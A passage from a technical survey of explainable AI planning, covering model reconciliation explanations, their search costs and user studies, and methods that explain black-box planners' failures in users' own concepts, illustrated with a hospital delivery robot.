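The lift rule satisfies the nurse today. But if a colleague mentions the ramp rule tomorrow, the trip will look impossible to her, even though everything she was told is true, because she still thinks the cart was on the ramp. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest explanation that no further true correction can overturn. Here it consists of the lift rule and the fact that the cart was not on the ramp. It can leave out the ramp rule, because learning that rule later would not make the trip look impossible.

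Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know about the tucking sees a wasted step. Her model lacks three features: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The short explanation gives her only the first, which is enough to make the plan optimal in her model. But if she later reads that driving requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate action for that and think the plan is faulty again. The lasting explanation consists of the other two features and doesn't include the first.

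That explanation also has a gap, because it doesn't tell the user why Fetch tucks its arm. A user who knows only those two features will think that Fetch could have lowered its torso without tucking its arm, at the same cost. The definition allows this because it requires only that no other plan have a lower cost.

The best guide to which kind of explanation a user needs seems to be how long she will work with the robot. The short explanation is enough for a visitor. A nurse who will work with the robot every day for years will learn more rules, and any of them could invalidate an explanation that was only just sufficient.

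### Searching for the smallest correction

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the user's model. It tries all single changes, then pairs, and so on, until it finds a corrected model in which the plan is optimal. To save time, it first tries changes to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the user would expect. The search for a lasting explanation starts from the planner's model and undoes as many corrections as it can while keeping the plan optimal. The remaining corrections are the explanation. If undoing a set of corrections makes the plan suboptimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

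Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on twelve standard planning problems, deleting features at random from each to create a user's model. In Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks, they deleted 10 features, and the smallest complete explanations had 2 or 3. For a planetary rover, 1 or 2 corrections out of 10 were enough. In a parcel delivery task, the explanations needed 4 or 5 of the 5 deleted features, so they were little or no shorter than a full list of the deletions. The smallest explanations took between 12 and 127 seconds to find, and the lasting ones took up to about an hour.

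The search time grows quickly because $n$ differences allow $2^n$ corrected models, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. In another set of Blocksworld tests, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with 3 differences and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with 10. An approximate version replaces the check for optimality with simpler ones, such as whether the plan works and whether the user's expected plan fails. It was sometimes faster, but in two of the twelve problems it returned three corrections when five were necessary.

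According to *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022), the most widely studied form of the problem is $\Sigma^p_2$-complete. Researchers believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. Here, the check is hard because it must rule out any lower-cost plan. Progress on the search has been slow. Sreedharan and Bercher found in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (2026) that most methods still relied on blind breadth-first search. They proposed translating the whole task into problems that existing planners can solve.

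There may be several smallest explanations, and people may not find them equally good, as the theory assumes. *Towards understanding user preferences for explanation types* (2019), a short report on choosing between such explanations, found that people preferred corrections about the effects of actions.

The same approach can explain why no plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies it to tasks with continuously changing quantities, such as the water level in a tank. The program looks for small groups of constraints that cannot all be true at once and uses them to correct a user who thinks the goal can be reached.

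### What people offered and what they asked for

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, presented in 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues tested the idea on people in a simulated search of a damaged building. The map used by the robot inside shows which passages are blocked by rubble, while the commander outside has a map from before the disaster. Their two models differ only in the map.

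In one experiment, participants took the robot's place. They saw the true map, the plan and the commander's map, and had to convince the commander that the plan was correct and the best available by marking changes on his map. Each explained 12 plans. The researchers told ten participants to use as little information as possible, and these participants mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. The other 12, who were not told this, mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers had expected them to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, and suggest that they didn't because the maps had few differences and nobody was in a hurry.

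The experiment can't show that people naturally explain plans by correcting a model, because participants were told to annotate the map. What they added unasked is more informative. Participants tended to agree that the map changes were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient, and many wrote extra comments. Some compared the plan with a particular alternative that the commander might have in mind, and some compared costs. Others left out corrections that the commander could work out from events. If he sees the robot come through a passage he thought was blocked, nobody needs to tell him that it was open. Similarly, the nurse who watches the robot come up the ramp doesn't need to be told about the ramp.

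In the other experiment, 27 participants played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's plan was the best possible or merely workable, and they could ask for an explanation first. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. The researchers also announced a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible. Participants received $10 and up to $10 more for a high score.

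People who asked for an explanation mostly judged the plan correctly. They recognised the best plans when the explanation was complete, and mostly concluded only that the plan would work when the explanation showed no more than that. This is good evidence that people can use such corrections, but weaker evidence that the corrections caused the good judgements, because the analysis covers only people who asked and doesn't compare them with a group given no explanation.

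The theory was less successful at predicting when people would ask. It implies that a user needs an explanation exactly when the plan is not optimal in her own model. Yet when the plan was already the best one on their map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, add that participants did not ask in around 40% of the cases where they should have. These shares are rough, because the 2019 paper refers to 382 cases that called for an explanation, although 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324. The researchers attribute the unneeded requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the fact that people don't plan perfectly. Imperfect planning probably explains the missing requests too, since somebody who cannot find the shortest route on her map won't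 notice that the robot's route is longer. Participants also differed, with one group asking readily and another seldom asking.

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects, though this can raise the plan's cost. In the study, the robot's own best plan had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. The plan that looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16, while a compromise with one correction averaged 8.5.

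### When the system does not know what the user believes

All these results depend on having the user's model. The experimenters had it because they drew the commander's map themselves. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states two assumptions of the basic method: that the planner's model is correct, and that the planner has access to an approximation of the user's. Either can fail on the ward. The first fails if theatre has just released the lift and the robot's data is out of date, in which case the robot would try to correct a nurse who is right. More often, the second will fail because nobody has written down what the nurse believes.

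One remedy is to work with a set of possible models. If $k$ features of the nurse's model are uncertain, there are $2^k$ candidates. Sreedharan and colleagues look for a single explanation that makes the plan optimal in all of them, and they only need to check the two extremes. The most permissive model includes every uncertain effect that could help and leaves out every uncertain precondition. The strictest model leaves out those effects and includes those preconditions. A plan that works in the strictest model works in all the candidates, and if no plan beats it in the most permissive model, no plan beats it in any of them. With 16 candidates, this method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for treating each separately, but its explanations include things the nurse already knows.

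### Asking the user

The system can also ask a question before it explains. In the damaged building, the robot might ask whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If he does, the robot's plan is already the best one in every model he could still have, and it doesn't need to explain anything. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on 30 problems with simulated users. The explanations often became shorter, but the questions take up the user's time too. Together, the questions and corrections outnumbered the corrections in the single explanation for everybody in 19 problems, and were fewer in only 4.

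In *On Model Reconciliation*, Ho and Tran (2022) describe a robot that needs no initial estimate of the user's model. The robot proposes its plan, at first with no corrections. The user can accept it, object that a correction is redundant, report which step seems impossible and why, or offer a more efficient plan. The robot infers from the reply which feature the user may be missing and tries again with that correction.

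In their example, block a sits on block b and the goal is to have b on a. The robot has a four-step plan, but the user thinks one step, putting b on a, is enough. The robot replies that the arm must be holding b first. The user then suggests picking b up and putting it on a, and learns that the arm can't pick up a block with something on top of it. At this point she agrees with the robot's plan. She is still wrong about a third action, but neither side notices because the mistake doesn't affect this task.

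Ho and Tran tested the method on Blocksworld, delivery and rover problems, with a second program in the user's role. The two programs agreed after one to seven rounds. The method was usually slower than methods that know the user's model, since both sides have to replan repeatedly. It also assumes that both parties are truthful and understand each other perfectly. After every correction, the user must find the best plan in her own model or say exactly which precondition fails. This condition is harder to meet, and the commanders who overlooked longer routes would have struggled with it.

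*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) likewise rejects the assumption of a known user model, because people would find it cumbersome to supply everything they believe. Its dialogue also covers disagreements about the current situation. For example, the user may see an object that the robot has not registered, without knowing that the robot is missing anything.

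### Learning from reactions which information helps

A system may not need the user's beliefs at all if it can predict what will stop her being surprised. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, start from a fixed list of messages about the robot's model, such as "fragile boxes must go to station 1 for inspection". They show people some of the messages and then the robot's behaviour, and people mark each step as understandable or not. From these labels a program learns a function $L(\tau, m)$, which is 1 if people who have seen the messages $m$ will understand step $\tau$, and otherwise 0. For a new course of behaviour $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, it chooses the messages that minimise

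$$\text{cost}(m) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - L(\tau_i, m)\bigr)$$

The first term is the effort of communicating the messages, and the sum counts the steps that remain puzzling. A larger $\alpha$ favors saying more to avoid confusion.

After simulations in three small grid worlds, the researchers recruited 45 people online to watch a warehouse robot make a detour to an inspection station. They dropped seven who had found nothing surprising before any explanation. A decision tree, which classifies cases by a series of simple tests, learned from the other 38 and scored 0.935 on labels held back from training. How impressive that score is depends on how many steps people found understandable anyway. The researchers also didn't use the program to explain anything to new users.

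The most interesting result is that people did not need to be told that the box was fragile. By the formal definition, a user has to learn both that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes require inspection. The decision tree predicted that the second message would be enough, because people who see the detour can guess that the box is fragile. A method that computes the smallest correction from two models would miss this, since it assumes that users change only what they are told to change.

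The approach needs earlier users whose knowledge resembles the new user's. In the experiment, everyone had studied the same facts and passed a test on them. On a ward with both new and experienced nurses, the average reaction might not match any individual nurse's.

### Recognising a type of user

Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, sort users into types. They collect labels from several observers and find the smallest set of messages that would clear up all of each observer's confusion. Observers who need similar messages go into the same group. To choose the number of groups, the program counts how often members of a group disagree about the same step after receiving the same messages. It stops adding groups when another group no longer reduces the disagreement much.

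A new user doesn't have to say which type she is. The system starts with a probability $b(t)$ for each type $t$ and updates it after every reaction:

$$b_{\text{new}}(t) \propto b(t) \prod_i P(l_i \mid \tau_i, m, t)$$

Here $l_i$ is the user's label for step $\tau_i$. If the hospital robot initially assigns equal probability to a nurse being new or experienced, and the detour surprises 90% of new nurses but only 20% of experienced ones, then her surprise raises the probability that she is new from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. The system can also briefly delay an explanation, because her reaction without it shows more clearly what she knows.

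With simulated observers, the grouping found the correct types in three of four settings. In the fourth, it merged two types of observer who were never puzzled, which does no harm. Soni and colleagues then ran a study with 40 people who watched a rescue robot. Half received explanations adapted to their type, and the other half received explanations meant to work for every type.

| Average per participant | Adapted | Same for every type |
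|---|---|---|
| Time taken, in seconds | 100.85 | 120.48 |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Correct answers in a final quiz, out of 4 | 3.45 | 2.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. People therefore gain from hearing only what they need, at least when the system has the right types to choose from. The system had the right types in this study because the researchers invented five, gave each participant the mistaken beliefs of one of them, and trained the system on simulated observers who were already grouped correctly. It is still unknown whether real nurses fall into a handful of types that a program can discover.

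### The same terms on both sides

In all these methods, uncertainty about the user's model means uncertainty about which features it contains, and those features come from the planner's side. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that both models use the same formal language, and Ho and Tran assume that the user and the robot share all the terms for facts and actions. Learning from reactions needs no model of the user, but it doesn't fully avoid the assumption, because somebody has to write the list of messages and the program describes every situation by the robot's own features. The program will learn from people's reactions to stop choosing a message that means nothing to them, but it has no way to find better words.

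If the engineer had never renamed the terms in his code, the smallest correction for the new nurse would be "take-lift requires zone_7_state = 0", which is true and complete, but she wouldn't understand it.

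## Stating a black-box planner's rules in the user's own terms

An engineer can rename a code such as "zone_7_state" only if the task model contains it. If the hospital robot instead plans with a simulator of the building that stores each situation as several thousand unlabelled numbers, there is no line reading "take-lift requires zone_7_state = 0" to translate. The engineer can only run the simulator from different situations and see whether the lift ride works or fails. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that recovers a single rule from such trials and states it in words that users supplied.

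The method works whether the planner's internal model is a simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens next, or a very large table, as long as a program can try out actions in it. Sreedharan and colleagues think the system, not the user, should do the translating. The explanation is post hoc, meaning a program works it out after the planner has made its choice.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways of making an opaque agent readable. One is to imitate its choices with something simpler, such as a decision tree. The other, which the method described here uses, is to build a readable version of the task the agent faces. From a readable rule of the task, the nurse would learn that the lift ride couldn't have worked, whereas a readable copy of the robot's choices would show her only that it takes the corridor when the lift is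 held, which she can see for herself.

### What the user supplies and what the program does with it

The user supplies concepts and a foil. A concept is something she has a word for and can check as true or false in a given situation, such as "lift free" or "porter nearby". For each concept, a program trains a classifier on example situations where the concept is true and others where it is false. The classifiers convert any internal state $s$ into $\mathbb{C}(s)$, the set of concepts that are true in it. The foil is a complete alternative plan, here to load the box, take the lift and unload.

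The program first runs the foil in the planner's internal model. If the foil is as good as the original plan, the system can switch to it. Otherwise, the foil either fails or has a higher cost, and the program uses a different search for each case. A foil that runs to the end without reaching the goal also counts as a failure. The program adds an imaginary last action that works only in goal situations, so such a foil fails at that action.

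To explain a failure, the program looks only at the first action that fails and names one missing precondition. Sreedharan and colleagues justify this with social science research that found people prefer selective explanations. But a selective explanation hides any second obstacle. If the lift is held and the robot is also too heavy for it, a nurse who hears only about the hold may get theatre to release the lift and see the robot take the corridor anyway.

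The rule also only has to hold near the situation in question. The program starts from situations that occur in the plan or the foil, takes random actions, and stops after a set number of steps, so it learns only from nearby situations. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which touching a skull kills the player's character unless he has a sword. The full rule for walking left is "not next to a skull, or has a sword". There is no sword on the first screen, so a program that samples only that screen learns "not next to a skull". This shorter rule is correct on that screen, but a player who takes it as a rule of the whole game will be wrong later.

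Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a symbolic description with the right behaviour always exists if the numbers of nearby states and actions are finite. But they do this by inventing a separate concept for every state, so the proof doesn't show that a description exists in terms a nurse would use. That depends on the hospital and her vocabulary.

### Searching for the missing precondition

The search rests on one observation. If the lift ride works in some situation, then nothing that is false in that situation can be a precondition of the lift ride. In symbols, let $s_{fail}$ be the state in which action $a$ failed. The list of suspects starts as

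$$H = \mathbb{C} \setminus \mathbb{C}(s_{fail}),$$

the concepts that were absent at the failure. For every sampled state $s$ in which $a$ works, the program replaces $H$ with $H \cap \mathbb{C}(s)$.

Suppose the nurse has named six concepts. "Robot at the stores" and "box loaded" were true when the lift ride failed, so neither can be what was missing. That leaves four suspects, and the program samples four nearby situations:

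| Situation | Lift ride works? | Lift free | Porter nearby | Ward door open | Battery full | Suspects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure | no | no | no | no | no | all four |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | lift free, porter nearby, battery full |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes | no | no change |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | lift free, battery full |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | lift free |

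In situation 1 the robot rode the lift while the ward door was shut, so an open door is not a requirement. In situation 2 the ride failed although the lift was free, because the robot was already on the ward. A failure can always have some other cause, so we learn nothing from situation 2. Situation 3 rules out the porter as a requirement, and situation 4 rules out the battery. The nurse can now read that the robot couldn't take the lift because the lift was not free.

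In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues explain when the program can stop. If the list of concepts is known to be complete, it can stop as soon as only one concept remains that could explain the failure, since one of the listed concepts must have been missing. If none remain, the user's concepts are not enough to explain the failure, and the system has to ask for more. Otherwise, the program continues until it has used a fixed number of samples, and the remaining concepts are the most likely explanations.

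The sampled situations have to vary enough to separate the candidate concepts. If the random walks are so short that theatre never releases the lift, the ride always fails and the program can't rule out any of the four candidates. If the nurse has also named "no trolley at the lift doors", more sampling can't separate that concept from theatre having the lift, because in this hospital the trolley stands there whenever theatre has the lift and at no other time. The program might then report the trolley as the cause, although it has no effect in the simulator. Both explanations would predict the same failures unless a porter left an empty trolley in front of a free lift.

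The basic search also assumes that an action's preconditions are a list of concepts that must all be true. A rule such as "not next to a skull, or has a sword" doesn't have this form. Sreedharan and colleagues show that the program can always convert such a rule to this form by combining the user's concepts into compound ones, without asking her for more. In their experiments, they added only the negation of each concept. A nurse could understand a compound of two or three of her terms, but a compound of ten would be about as unhelpful to her as zone 7.

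The book also describes a more ambitious version, which learns the preconditions and effects of every action and then applies the methods of model reconciliation to the learned model. This takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. If the concepts are incomplete, a model learned from enough samples can err only by being too permissive, so a foil that fails in the model also fails in reality. The single-rule method is a special case of model reconciliation in which the program treats the user's model as empty, so it doesn't take into account whether the nurse already knew the rule.

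### When the foil works but costs more

Now suppose the robot is again allowed to wait 12 minutes for the lift. The lift route has a total cost of 16, compared with 11 for the corridor. All the preconditions for taking the lift are met, so the nurse needs to learn why the lift route has the higher cost.

The cost of an action may depend on many features of the situation. The program doesn't try to work out the whole dependence. It looks for a lower bound on the cost of action $a$ whenever certain concepts are true:

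$$C^{abs}(\{c_1, \dots, c_k\}, a) = \min \{\, C(s,a) : c_1, \dots, c_k \text{ are true in } s \,\}$$

The program estimates a lower bound on an action's cost by trying the action in sampled states that contain a given set of concepts and keeping the smallest cost found. An explanation assigns a set of concepts to each step of the foil so that the lower bounds add up to more than the original plan's cost.

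Suppose the ride took 14, 10 and 17 minutes, including the wait, in the sampled situations with the lift held, which gives a lower bound of 10. In the situations with the box loaded, rides took between 2 and 17 minutes, so "box loaded" gives a bound of only 2. The program therefore picks "lift held" for that step. Loading and unloading take at least 1 minute each, so the total is at least 12, already more than the corridor's 11. The nurse reads that using the lift while it is held takes at least 10 minutes. It would have taken 14 this morning, but she doesn't need that figure to see that the corridor was better.

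The program begins with at most one concept per step and allows more only if the total is too low. If it had also sampled a morning when theatre gave up the lift after three minutes, the ride would have cost 5, so the bound would have dropped to 5 and the total to 7. It would then have tried pairs, and "lift held, patient not yet in theatre" might have brought the bound back to 10. Sreedharan and colleagues call the procedure greedy and say it may miss the smallest explanation, but it worked well enough in the cases they tried.

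A minimum over samples is a biased estimate. It can be too high but never too low, because the program may never have tried the situation with the lowest value. One unseen case can therefore refute a statement that something takes "at least" 10 minutes, which is one reason for attaching a probability to every explanation.

### How sure the program can be

The confidence estimate uses Bayes' rule. A true precondition is present in every situation where the action works. An irrelevant concept is present in only some of them, and Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it occurs there as often as it does anywhere nearby. Let $p$ be that frequency, and let $q$ be the probability, before the next sample, that the concept is a precondition. If the program then sees the concept in a situation where the action works, the new probability is

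$$\frac{q}{q + p\,(1-q)}.$$

The strength of the evidence depends on $p$. If the lift is seldom free, finding it free every time the robot rides it would be unlikely unless the robot needs a free lift. Finding the corridor lights on is almost no evidence that the robot needs them if they are nearly always on. The table starts from a probability of one half, and its last column uses a classifier with false positive and false negative rates of 1%.

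| The concept is true in | Seen once where the action works | Seen five times | Judged absent once, by the imperfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of situations | 0.91 | over 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 90% of situations | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

With a perfect classifier, the last column would contain zeros, because one working ride without the concept would rule the concept out. Real classifiers make mistakes, so this rule is too strict. Suppose the program samples a fifth situation in which the ride works, and the classifier wrongly classifies the lift as not free. The basic search then removes the only remaining suspect and reports that the nurse's vocabulary is deficient, even though she named the right concept at the start. Sreedharan and colleagues had this problem in their own tests, although their classifiers for Montezuma's Revenge were right 99.72% of the time on average. At that rate,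 a classifier makes between one and two mistakes in 500 states. Their final version therefore lowers a suspect's probability after each apparent absence and removes the suspect only when its probability falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.01.

The same reasoning applies to costs, where $p$ is the share of all trials of the action that cost at least the stated amount. If most lift rides take more than ten minutes anyway, a ride that long while the lift is held is weak evidence that holding it matters.

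#### A correct answer with a confidence of 0.511

In one test on Montezuma's Revenge, the program found the right precondition but gave it a probability of only 0.511. In the paper's main text, this is the lowest result, but the appendix gives an average of 0.5044 for three of the results, so both can't be right. Either way, the program gave a correct answer a probability barely above one half.

This is because the preconditions were negative facts, such as not being on the rope, which are almost always true. If a concept is true in 99.95% of situations, seeing it 88 times raises the probability that it is a precondition from 0.5 to only 0.511. The program chose the answer by elimination, after around 100 samples had pushed every other candidate below the threshold.

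The estimate doesn't account for that. It judges each concept separately and ignores the fact that something must be missing. If the list of concepts were known to be complete, the last one not ruled out would certainly be the reason. Without that knowledge, the low estimate reasonably reflects the chance that the true reason is something nobody named. But it creates a practical problem, because the method is supposed to show users only explanations above a chosen level of confidence. A level of 0.9 would have suppressed all four explanations for Montezuma's Revenge, all of them correct. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest choosing the level by how much harm a wrong explanation would do, which is sensible but doesn't raise the low estimates for common concepts.

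#### What the estimate takes for granted

The general form of the calculation accounts for which other concepts are present. For their experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues simplified it by assuming that concepts occur independently. They could see that this assumption was false, so they did not test it. Many of the concepts that users had listed were correlated or were different names for the same thing.

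The researchers checked the assumption that irrelevant concepts are as common where an action works as elsewhere. In a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, the largest difference was 0.018. The matching assumption about costs held less well, with differences of up to 0.11. For one of the two games in the cost check, they left out the concepts most closely tied to the one that controlled the cost. The assumption is most likely to fail for these concepts, which are also the ones that could mislead a user. In the hospital example, a trolley would be absent far more often during successful rides than at other times. The program would count this as evidence for a rule about trolleys, and its confidence would rise with every sample.

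### Tests on two video games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search for preconditions on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character climbs between platforms, avoids enemies and collects a key. The internal state was the contents of the game machine's memory. They counted an action as a failure if it led to the character's death or left him where he was. They wrote ten concepts for each of two screens, doubled the list by adding negations, and chose four foils:

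| The foil | The missing precondition |
|---|---|
| Move right instead of jumping right | not on the rope |
| Walk left over the edge instead of using the ladder | not on the left ledge |
| Walk left into the skull instead of jumping over it | no skull on the left |
| Move down instead of waiting | the way down is clear of the crab |

The program found the expected precondition every time within its budget of 500 samples. It gave the rule about the crab a probability of 0.86, since a clear way down is less common than not being on a rope.

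In Sokoban, a player pushes a box to a target. The researchers invented one version with a switch and another with pink cells from which pushing costs 10 instead of 1. In one form of the switch version, the switch had to be on before the box would move, and in the other it only lowered the cost of pushing. Here the concepts came from students who had played the game (18 for the switch version and 32 for the pink-cell version), and the classifiers worked on images. The program again found the right answers, with an average confidence above 0.99 for the costs.

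These results show that the searches work on real game software with imperfect classifiers, and that a program can pick one relevant concept out of as many as 64, counting negations. They are only weak evidence of how often the method would succeed on users' questions, because there were only a handful of foils, all chosen by the researchers. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers also wrote the concepts and made sure they covered the failures. The Sokoban tests are more convincing in this respect, because people who didn't know the method supplied the words.

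### Which explanations people preferred

Sreedharan and colleagues then asked students to choose the more useful of two explanations of the same foil. For failures, one explanation named the missing precondition, and the other showed only the failing action and the situation in which it failed. Of 20 participants, 19 chose the explanation that named the precondition. For costs, one explanation linked an action's cost to a concept, and the other listed the exact cost of each step. In the main results, 16 of 20 chose the explanation that used the concept.

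The paper's appendix gives 14 of 20 for the cost explanations, rather than 16. An exact binomial test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.01 for 16 and 0.12 for 14, so if the lower count is right, the preference could easily be due to chance. The printed p-values don't match either count. They don't match the 19 of 20 either, but that result would be significant under any reasonable test.

The researchers had wondered whether people would find the extra information a burden, since the plainer explanations were shorter. For preconditions, they clearly did not. But the plain alternative gave no reason, so the result mostly shows that people would rather have a reason than be told again what happened. Participants also rated how complete their chosen explanation was, and the averages were 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. The few who said what was missing mostly wanted to know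 more about the rules, such as which actions would have worked in that situation.

### Whether the explanations helped people play

To measure understanding, the researchers had other students play the Sokoban version in which the switch must be on before the box will move. Nobody told them about the switch. If they pushed the box too early, the game ended and they saw an explanation, then had to start again. One group read which precondition was missing, while the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that matter most to a trained AI player. The highlighted area always included the switch.

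| Average per participant | Missing precondition (23 people) | Saliency map (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, in seconds | 43.8 | 134.2 |
| Steps to finish | 35.9 | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.021 and 0.038. The group with saliency maps took about one and a half times as many steps but three times as long, so they probably spent much of the extra time wondering what to do. Their average of 134 seconds has a margin of 62 seconds either way, which suggests that some very slow players account for part of the gap. The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those people did not report having looked at the explanation, and they don't say how many of the 12 came from each group. If people who were baffled by the saliency map were more likely to ignore it, including the discarded responses would have made the difference larger,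 but it could also have made it smaller.

The experiment can't establish that people do better when a system uses their terms, because the two groups received different information as well as different terms. A player who read "The switch was not on" learned what went wrong and almost learned what to do. A player who saw the switch highlighted learned only that it was important to an AI player. The switch could have been a trap to avoid, and the highlighted area contained other things as well. A player who got the same vague hint in words, such as "pay attention to the switch", might have been just as slow.

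To isolate the effect of vocabulary, an experiment would have to give both groups the same rule. One group could read that pushing requires the switch to be on, and the other that pushing requires cell 14 to have the value 2, with some way for a patient player to find out what that means. Sreedharan and colleagues chose the saliency map because they knew of no other existing method that could explain the failure without extra knowledge of the task. The comparison is therefore a fair test of which available tool is more useful, which was their stated hypothesis. Some later work compares giving an explanation with giving none, which also cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the information. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, describes a trial with 70 participants, 33 of whom received no explanation.

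The terms were also not really the participants' own, because the students who played the game were not the people who had named the concepts. Before the game, both groups studied five concepts and took a quiz on recognising them. The experiment therefore tested words that people had just learned, which is closer to training nurses in a hospital robot's terms than to having the robot learn theirs.

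The method also has a limit that no user study of this kind would reveal. It explains why a plan is better than the foil according to the internal model, but not how the planner arrived at the plan. Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that an agent trained by trial and error may not use its own model correctly. The robot might avoid a held lift because of a quirk of its training, while the simulator independently shows that the ride would have failed. The nurse would then learn correctly that the ride would have failed, but would wrongly believe that the robot avoided the lift for that reason.

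### From one rule to a description of what the system can do

This method can help a user only if she already has a foil in mind. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) observe that newcomers often don't know what to ask. Their program describes in the user's terms everything an agent can do, and she doesn't have to ask a question first.

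One example uses a game modelled on The Legend of Zelda. The agent's actions are keystrokes, which don't show whether it can defeat a monster. The program gives the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through, and translates them into the user's concepts. Many keystrokes change nothing that the user has a word for, so a long run reduces to a few changes, such as the monster going from alive to dead. The program treats each change as a candidate capability.

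The program then has to find out when each capability is available. For each concept, the capability may require it to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The program looks for a test that would give different results under two of these possibilities, sets up the situation for it in the simulator, and has the agent try to get from there to the next situation. If the agent defeats a living monster, for instance, the program can discard the hypothesis that the monster must already be dead. The finished description might be that if the player is next to the monster and the monster is alive, the player can defeat it.

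Unlike the search for a missing precondition, which describes facts about the building such as whether the lift ride works, this method describes what the robot can achieve on its own. Whether it can deliver dressings also depends on how well it plans, so the answer can change after a software update. In a user study, people who read these descriptions answered questions about the agent's behaviour faster and more accurately than people who were given only its basic actions. The method assumes that the agent's world is predictable and fully visible, and that the program already has a definition of every concept the user named.

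### Newer ways to detect a concept

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, to judge whether a fact is true. *ViPlan* (2025) is a benchmark that includes this approach. A program turns each fact in a task model into a yes-or-no question about an image of the scene, then passes the answers to a conventional planner. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) uses similar questions to check an action's preconditions before the robot acts and the action's effects afterwards. These questions are about concrete facts, such as whether the robot is holding the cup, whereas an earlier method checked only whether the action had succeeded. Both checks improved the robot's performance in simulation, and checking the effects helped more.

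Neither system was built to answer a user's "why not?", but both could replace a laborious part of the older method. If a general model can judge "porter nearby" from the phrase itself, nobody has to collect hundreds of examples to train a classifier. The program would still need an estimate of how often the model is wrong, because a few mistaken answers in several hundred samples can eliminate the true precondition. Some concepts also can't be judged from an image. A camera at the lift can show a trolley, but not that theatre rang down two minutes ago to reserve the lift. *ViPlan* uses the simulator's records to supply facts that are out of view, which helps only where such records exist in a readable form.

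Long lists of concepts are a separate difficulty, because each concept adds a candidate that the samples have to rule out. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that select the concepts most relevant to an agent's decisions. The selected concepts improved performance both when the agent worked alone and when it worked with people. In the hospital, such a selection could remove the need to test whether the robot needs the corridor lights on. It would help less with the trolley at the lift doors, because the trolley's presence there predicts the robot's choices about as well as the real rule does.

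## Collecting the user's terms and noticing when they are not enough

The search for a missing precondition can only return a concept already on its list. Before the robot can explain anything in the nurse's words, somebody has to collect those words and connect each one to the situations it covers.

### Where the words come from

The obvious way to collect terms is to ask the people who will read the explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues let graduate students play their two versions of Sokoban in a web browser, then asked them which facts mattered for particular actions, such as pushing the box. The students had first seen three sample concepts from the game Pac-Man.

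The researchers merged descriptions that seemed to mean the same thing, left out entries that described a strategy instead of a situation, and dropped two entries from each list because they couldn't make sense of them. They then wrote a script to find examples of each concept, and trained a classifier for a concept only if its script found more than ten.

| | Switch version | Pink-cell version |
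|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 6 | 7 |
| of these, about pushing / about moving | 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 |
| Different concepts | 25 | 38 |
| Concepts kept | 18 | 32 |
| Positive examples per concept, on average | 216 | 178 |

The six students' list had 25 concepts, rather than the four or five it would have had if they had all thought of the same ones, so they noticed different things. Some of this variety came from the survey, because some students answered about pushing and others about moving. The paper doesn't report how many students named each concept, so we can't tell whether a seventh student would have added four more or none. A hospital that asked only two nurses would probably miss many concepts that other nurses would name.

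The 50 classifiers also needed a lot of labelling, about 9,600 positive examples going by the averages in the table, for a game with one box and one target. Scripts could pick these examples out of the game automatically, but a nurse would have to point them out one at a time.

The work of collecting terms can be shared. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that experts in a field build a common database of concepts, as one group of medical researchers has done. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest drawing on system developers, written documents, and ready-made programs that recognise objects in a picture and the relations between them. Each source has its own vocabulary, however. The lift's manual might use "priority service" for a held lift, and an object recogniser can find a trolley but has no category for "held".

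### Tying a word to the situations it covers

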